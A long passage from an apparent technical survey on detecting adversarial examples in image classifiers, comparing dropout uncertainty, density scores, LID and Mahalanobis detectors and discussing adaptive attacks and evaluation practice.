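Dropout only approximates Bayesian inference, so its failure doesn't show that Bayesian uncertainty is a bad way to detect attacks. Smith and Gal think the approximation causes the failure. Dropout is a form of variational inference, which tends to settle on one cluster of good weights and miss the others, making the model overconfident. To test for this overconfidence, they compressed MNIST images to points on a two-dimensional map, turned points from all over the map back into images, and measured a dropout network's uncertainty about each one. The map had "holes" where the network was confident about images that were essentially nonsense.

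Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) found a similar problem in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* when they compared dropout with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. A detector for unusual inputs depends on uncertainty rising in the gaps between training data and beyond its edges, and dropout failed to capture the rise that the other models showed there.

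Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, went further and proved that a perfect Bayesian network would have no adversarial examples. They define an adversarial example as one that the network misclassifies confidently, with an output above 1 − ε for the wrong class, where ε might be 0.1. The proof has two main conditions:

1. The network classifies every training image with complete certainty, and its answer stays the same under every transformation that preserves the true label, such as a small shift.
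2. Around each training image, including its transformed versions, there is a small region where the network's answer stays confident and correct. Everywhere outside these regions, the mutual information is higher than the entropy of an output split between ε and 1 − ε.

The network doesn't make a confident mistake on any altered image. If the image is inside one of these regions, the network classifies it correctly. If it is outside all of them, the entropy of the output is at least as high as the mutual information, so no class can have an output above 1 − ε.

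The proof is correct but assumes much of what a defender would want to know. The second condition nearly requires the network to be uncertain wherever it might be wrong. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved such a network exists and treat this as a question for experiments.

Their experiments used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples from the posterior much more accurately than dropout but is too slow for large networks. They trained on artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 and attacked with an iterative method that had won a 2017 competition. With pixel changes of up to 0.2, the attack changed the label of 97% of images on an ordinary network and 32% on the HMC network. Random noise of the same size changed the label of 3% and 23%, respectively. The attack therefore did little better than noise against the HMC network, but that network was also much more sensitive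 to noise than the ordinary one.

Gal and Smith also proposed combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, to fill in some of the holes. On photographs of cats and dogs, five networks together had an ROC-AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.63 for one. The attack in this test did not try to lower the uncertainty.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, cast doubt on much of the earlier evidence. Among other results, they re-examined Smith and Gal's detection test on cats and dogs, where mutual information had reached an ROC-AUC of 0.73 against the basic iterative method. They found three errors in the code: information leaked between the images in a test batch, the noisy images were wrongly cropped, and the attack applied the softmax function twice, which weakened it. After they corrected these errors, detection was no better than chance. The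 mathematical link between variance and mutual information still holds because it does not depend on the code.

They then tested HMC, dropout and two other approximations with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack closely related to BIM. They also designed a stronger version, PGD+, which uses 40 steps to make the network misclassify the image and another 40 to lower its uncertainty. At each step, the attack averages the predictions of 10 networks drawn from the posterior and follows the gradient of the loss for that average. Gal and Smith had drawn one new network for each gradient, which makes the gradient noisier.

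To measure how well uncertainty detects adversarial images, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, discarded those the network was most uncertain about, and measured its accuracy on the rest. They averaged the accuracy over every discard rate from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random discarding would score 50%, and a detector that always discarded natural images first would score 12.5%.

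| Data and method | Accuracy under PGD | Detection score, PGD | Detection score, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 0.6% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 0.5% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 6.7% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 5.4% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 4.2% | 22.9% | 19.7% |

FashionMNIST is a set of small grey images of clothing. Dropout did far worse than chance even against plain PGD, which makes no attempt to lower the uncertainty. As with BIM-B, the attack keeps pushing past the boundary, which makes the network confident. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing at detection, but HMC stayed above chance on MNIST and beat dropout on FashionMNIST. Better inference seems to help, but not nearly enough to make a dependable detector. Their HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, and it is not known whether a larger one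 would do better.

These attacks could also make larger changes than Carlini and Wagner needed. A change of 0.3 to every MNIST pixel, the most that Feng and colleagues allowed, has an L2 distortion of 8.4, more than twice Carlini and Wagner's 3.68. On CIFAR-10, the largest allowed change has a distortion of 1.7, compared with Carlini and Wagner's 1.1. The results therefore don't contradict the finding that dropout forces attacks to make larger changes. Feng and colleagues leave the effect of smaller changes on detection to future work.

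Newer attacks control uncertainty more directly. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses the entire output distribution that the model should produce. The attack searches within a fixed L2 distance of the original image for one whose average output is as close as possible to that distribution. It estimates gradients from samples, so it doesn't need an exact posterior. To evade a detector like Feinman and colleagues', the attacker could choose a distribution with 99% or more on the wrong class, which would automatically make the variance low.

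The best uncertainty measure also depends on the attack. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) found that measures of disagreement between models were relatively poor at detecting FGSM but the best at detecting PGD. It also includes a test that assumes adversarial images have lower uncertainty than natural ones, whereas Feinman and colleagues expected them to have higher uncertainty. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't be sure which measure to use, or whether to treat high or low uncertainty as suspicious.

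Researchers still report encouraging results on attacks that ignore the detector. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), the uncertainty for an attacked image rose from 0.278 to 0.555 as the maximum pixel change grew from 0.001 to 0.05. The attacks, FGSM and PGD, had no term to keep the uncertainty low, so the result provides little evidence about attackers who know about the score. Other work no longer relies on uncertainty alone. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on attacked images and includes PGD+ among its tests.

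## The combined detector and its later record

The density score misses altered images whose features resemble those of real training images, and the dropout uncertainty misses altered images far past the decision boundary. The combined detector uses both scores, so it may still flag an image that only one of them misses.

### The logistic regression

The detector first standardizes each score by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts the two on the same scale. A logistic regression then turns them into a probability:

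P(adversarial) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = b + w₁ · d + w₂ · u

Here d is the standardized density score (the released code uses the logarithm of the density) and u is the standardized dropout uncertainty. Training fits only three parameters, b, w₁ and w₂.

Suppose training gives b = −1, w₁ = −1.5 and w₂ = 1, so that low density and high uncertainty both raise the score. A natural image with d = 0.5 and u = −0.3 has s = −2.05, which gives an 11% probability of being adversarial. An altered image just past the decision boundary, with d = −1 and u = 2, gets 92%. If the attack continues until the network predicts the wrong class with little uncertainty, u might fall to −0.5. With the same density, the probability would then be 50%.

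Because s is a weighted sum, the regression can count either high or low uncertainty as evidence of an attack, but not both. This is a problem on CIFAR-10, where BIM-B nearly always lowered the uncertainty and the other attacks usually raised it.

To train the regression, Feinman and colleagues ran all four attacks on every training image that the network classified correctly. They used the altered images as positive examples and the originals as negative ones. For testing, they added noisy copies to the negative class to check that the detector doesn't flag every change to an image.

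For FGSM and BIM, the noise was Gaussian, with the same average L2 distance as the attack's changes. For JSMA and C&W, it set randomly chosen pixels to their minimum or maximum value, as many as the attack had changed. This makes the test harder because the noise itself causes the network to make mistakes. On SVHN, the network's accuracy was 92.2% on natural images and 79.2% on noisy ones.

Feinman and colleagues also left out test images that the network already misclassified, since an attacker has no reason to alter them. This made the test easier, and on CIFAR-10 it removed 17.4% of the natural images. An operator can't remove such images, and many of them probably have low density or high uncertainty, so the false positive rate in real use would probably be higher.

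### Results against known attacks

The table shows the combined detector's ROC-AUC in Feinman and colleagues' tests. The last row pools all the attacks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.57% | 72.23% | 89.04% |
| BIM-A | 97.23% | 81.05% | 82.12% |
| BIM-B | 82.06% | 95.41% | 99.91% |
| JSMA | 98.13% | 91.52% | 91.34% |
| C&W | 97.94% | 92.17% | 92.82% |
| Overall | 92.59% | 85.54% | 90.20% |

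The overall figures combine results that vary widely by attack and dataset. FGSM, the crudest of the attacks, was the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10, while BIM-B was the hardest on MNIST and the easiest on the other two datasets. The paper doesn't make clear whether one regression produced all these figures or a separate one was used for each attack.

The released code may not be the code used for the paper. It fits the regression to scores from the test images, including the noisy ones, and then measures the ROC-AUC on those same scores, whereas the paper describes training on altered training images, without noisy copies. The code also handles only one attack at a time and lacks the C&W attack, so it can't reproduce the paper's overall figures.

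Testing on the training data usually inflates results, but probably not by much here. The regression has three parameters, and for CIFAR-10 the code fits them to nearly 25,000 images. Ma and colleagues' results support this. They trained the regression on 80% of the correctly classified test images, tested it on the other 20%, and got these figures:

| Dataset and score | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
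|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, density | 78.12% | 98.14% | 98.61% | 68.77% | 95.15% |
| MNIST, dropout | 32.37% | 91.55% | 25.46% | 88.74% | 71.30% |
| MNIST, combined | 82.43% | 99.20% | 98.81% | 90.12% | 95.35% |
| CIFAR-10, density | 64.92% | 68.38% | 98.70% | 85.77% | 91.35% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 70.53% | 81.60% | 97.32% | 87.36% | 91.39% |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 70.40% | 81.33% | 98.90% | 88.91% | 93.77% |

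On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Ma and colleagues' results for the combined detector are within four percentage points of the original ones for every attack. On MNIST, the results differ by up to 17 points, perhaps because Ma and colleagues used a bandwidth of 3.79, about three times the value in Feinman and colleagues' released code.

Across the three datasets and five attacks, the combined detector beat the better of its two scores in 11 of 15 cases, but by at most 4.3 points, and it was slightly worse in the other four. Its main advantage is that the operator doesn't need to know which score will work. On MNIST, for example, dropout uncertainty did worse than chance against BIM-B, but the combined detector still reached 98.81%.

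### Does the detector depend on the attack?

Feinman and colleagues call their method "oblivious to the attack algorithm". This description fits the two scores, which need no adversarial examples, but not the regression, because they fitted its weights to the same attacks they used for testing. They criticize Metzen and colleagues' detector for needing adversarial examples in training, but theirs needs them too. A regression with three parameters can't memorize an attack the way a neural network can, but it can still learn a weight with the wrong sign.

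Ma and colleagues trained a detector for each score on CIFAR-10 using FGSM alone, then tested it on the other attacks. The density score transferred fairly well, with an ROC-AUC of 89.71% against BIM-B and 91.22% against C&W. Dropout uncertainty also did well against C&W, at 91.27%, but reached only 2.65% against BIM-B.

An ROC-AUC of 2.65% means that the detector ranked nearly every pair of images in the wrong order. Reversing the ranking would give 97.35%, almost the same as the 97.32% that dropout uncertainty reached when the training examples came from BIM-B. So the score separates the images equally well in both cases, and training only determines whether high or low uncertainty counts as suspicious. A defender who has seen only FGSM examples will make the wrong choice for BIM-B.

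Ma and colleagues didn't run this test on the combined detector. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on a different baseline, which combines the density score with the network's highest softmax output instead of the dropout uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, its ROC-AUC against BIM was 96.80% on one network when it was trained on BIM examples, and 3.10% when it was trained on FGSM examples. On another network, the figures were 82.28% and 16.16%. Again, each pair adds up to nearly 100%. Adding the density score didn't prevent this reversal, which suggests that the original combined detector could have the same problem.

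### Attacking both scores together

Carlini and Wagner attacked the density score and the dropout uncertainty separately, not the regression, so they didn't directly show that the combined detector fails. Their two attacks could be added together, however. What follows is an inference from those attacks, not an experiment:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( Σ loss_j(x′) + penalty(x′) )

The sum is the loss used in the successful attack on dropout uncertainty, and the penalty is the one used in the attack on the density score. Both already work well in a gradient search.

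An attacker's two goals, low uncertainty and high density, can conflict. On CIFAR-10, BIM-B made the network more certain but nearly always lowered the density, presumably because it pushed the adversarial images' features past those of real training images. A joint attack would have to stop sooner, which should be possible because many natural images of the target class have both high density and low uncertainty.

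The regression also gives the attacker some freedom because its output depends on a weighted sum, so a high density can offset somewhat raised uncertainty. The joint attack would probably need more distortion than an attack on either score alone, but only an experiment could show how much more.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reports the same measurement for a different combination, which joins the density score to two neural-network detectors. The detector by Gong and colleagues examines the image, and the one by Metzen and colleagues examines the activations of the classifier's inner layers. The combined system flags an input if any of the three detectors does.

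To attack the three detectors together, He and colleagues built an extra "adversarial" class from the highest detector output, as Carlini and Wagner had done for single detectors. This turned the whole system into one classifier that the C&W attack could target. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion rose from 0.11 without a defense to 0.18 with all three detectors. Spread evenly over the image, a distortion of 0.18 changes each pixel value by about 0.3% of its range, too little for anyone to notice.

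He and colleagues suspected that the detectors added so little because an image that evades one often evades the others. They built adversarial examples against each detector and tried them on the other two:

| Examples built against | Evaded Gong | Evaded Metzen | Evaded density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density score | 21% | 18% | 100% |

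The density score added almost nothing, because nearly every image that evaded one of the other detectors also evaded the density score. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that an ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 usually raises the density. Such overlap is a weaker explanation for the two neural networks, since examples built against one evaded the other only about half the time. Even so, evading all three detectors took very little extra distortion.

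This system didn't include dropout uncertainty, which on CIFAR-10 had forced a much larger increase in distortion, to 1.1, so the result doesn't directly apply to the combined detector. It does show that several detectors can disagree about many images and still be easy to fool at the same time.

He and colleagues also attacked feature squeezing, whose parts, like Feinman and colleagues' two scores, were designed to complement each other. Feature squeezing compares the network's output for an image with its outputs for a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colors. Smoothing is meant to undo large changes to a few pixels, and color reduction is meant to undo small changes to many. On MNIST, fooling the full detector took a distortion of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for color reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, it took 0.60 for the full detector and 0.95 for color reduction alone, so the attack on color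 reduction was probably far from optimal.

### Rival detectors

Later researchers mostly used the combined detector as a baseline to beat. Ma and colleagues proposed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance from a point. If r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbor, the estimate from k neighbors is:

LID = −1 / ( (1/k) · Σ log(r_i / r_k) )

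For example, four neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the LID is 12.5, because the neighbors are all nearly the same distance away, as they tend to be in a space with many dimensions. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial examples had higher LID than natural or noisy images. Their detector computes LID at every layer of the network, usually from 20 neighbors in a random batch of 100 natural images, and feeds the results to a logistic regression.

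A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) beat the combined detector on every dataset and attack tested. On CIFAR-10, LID's ROC-AUC was 98.94% against C&W, compared with 93.77% for the combined detector, and 82.38% against FGSM, compared with 70.40%. The attacker in these tests didn't know about either detector.

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on LID, adding an LID term to the C&W loss. The attack failed on every MNIST image and on more than 95% of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, even against a simpler version of the detector that used only one layer. They concluded that LID was harder to evade than the density score.

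*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a reason to distrust that result. Finding the nearest neighbors is not a differentiable operation, so a gradient-based attack gets poor directions. One of the paper's signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons is that it sometimes fails even with unlimited distortion. Ma and colleagues' attack had no limit on distortion and almost never succeeded.

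A much simpler attack worked. High-confidence adversarial examples evaded LID even though the attacker ignored the detector and attacked only the classifier. Ma and colleagues had left attack confidence to future work, and the attack code released by Ma (2018), in *Code for paper "Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality"*, sets κ to 0 by default, which produces images that barely cross the decision boundary. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found another gap: LID was ineffective against adversarial examples built on a different network. (Ma and colleagues told the authors of the obfuscated-gradients paper that they hadn't intended LID as a defense.)

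Lee and colleagues replaced the density score's Euclidean distance with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. If the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 4 in the second. Their detector measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, assuming all classes have the same pattern of variation. It does this at several layers and weights the results with logistic regression.

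The table shows the ROC-AUC against the C&W attack on CIFAR-10 for DenseNet and ResNet networks, with the regression trained on either C&W or FGSM examples.

| Detector | DenseNet, C&W | DenseNet, FGSM | ResNet, C&W | ResNet, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and highest softmax output | 58.72% | 53.21% | 55.93% | 56.30% |
| LID | 80.05% | 71.50% | 82.23% | 77.53% |
| Mahalanobis | 87.31% | 87.95% | 95.84% | 93.90% |

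The Mahalanobis detector did best, and its performance fell little or not at all when it was trained on FGSM examples. Its advantage over Feinman and colleagues' detector is less certain because the baseline lacks dropout uncertainty. The baseline scored 56% to 59%, far below the 93.77% that Ma and colleagues measured for the full combined detector, but the networks also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the missing uncertainty score. None of these attacks tried to evade the detector, so the ranking might not hold against one that did.

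### Evaluating a detector

Carlini and Wagner end their study by recommending that anyone who proposes a defense test it against strong iterative attacks, evaluate it on more than MNIST, report ROC curves, and release the code. Most importantly, they say, researchers should run an adaptive attack on their own detector and show that the attack fails.

Feinman and colleagues included a C&W attack, used three datasets, plotted ROC curves and released code, though it was incomplete. However, they didn't attack the detector itself. On CIFAR-10, the single-step FGSM attack evaded the combined detector more successfully than any of the iterative attacks. An iterative attack aimed at the detector should do at least as well as a single-step one, which suggests that the other attacks were easier to detect partly because they weren't designed to evade it.

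*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that researchers should count the best attack for each image instead of averaging over attacks. If two attacks each evade a detector on half of the images, but on different halves, the average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image. The pooled figures for the combined detector have this problem because an attacker with a copy of the detector could run all five attacks on an image and submit the version that looks least suspicious.

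Passing all these tests would be a major achievement, because a detector that withstands every attack implies a classifier that withstands smaller ones. If the combined detector withstood every attack on CIFAR-10 up to a distortion of 1.1, the amount Carlini and Wagner needed to defeat dropout uncertainty, then by Tramèr's reduction there would be a classifier that withstands every change up to 0.55, without any more training data. The published ROC-AUC figures don't establish this, since they cover only five particular attacks.

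Such a classifier would still be far too slow to use, so a fast, robust detector could exist even if no fast, robust classifier does. The proof shows only that detection does not avoid the underlying problem altogether.
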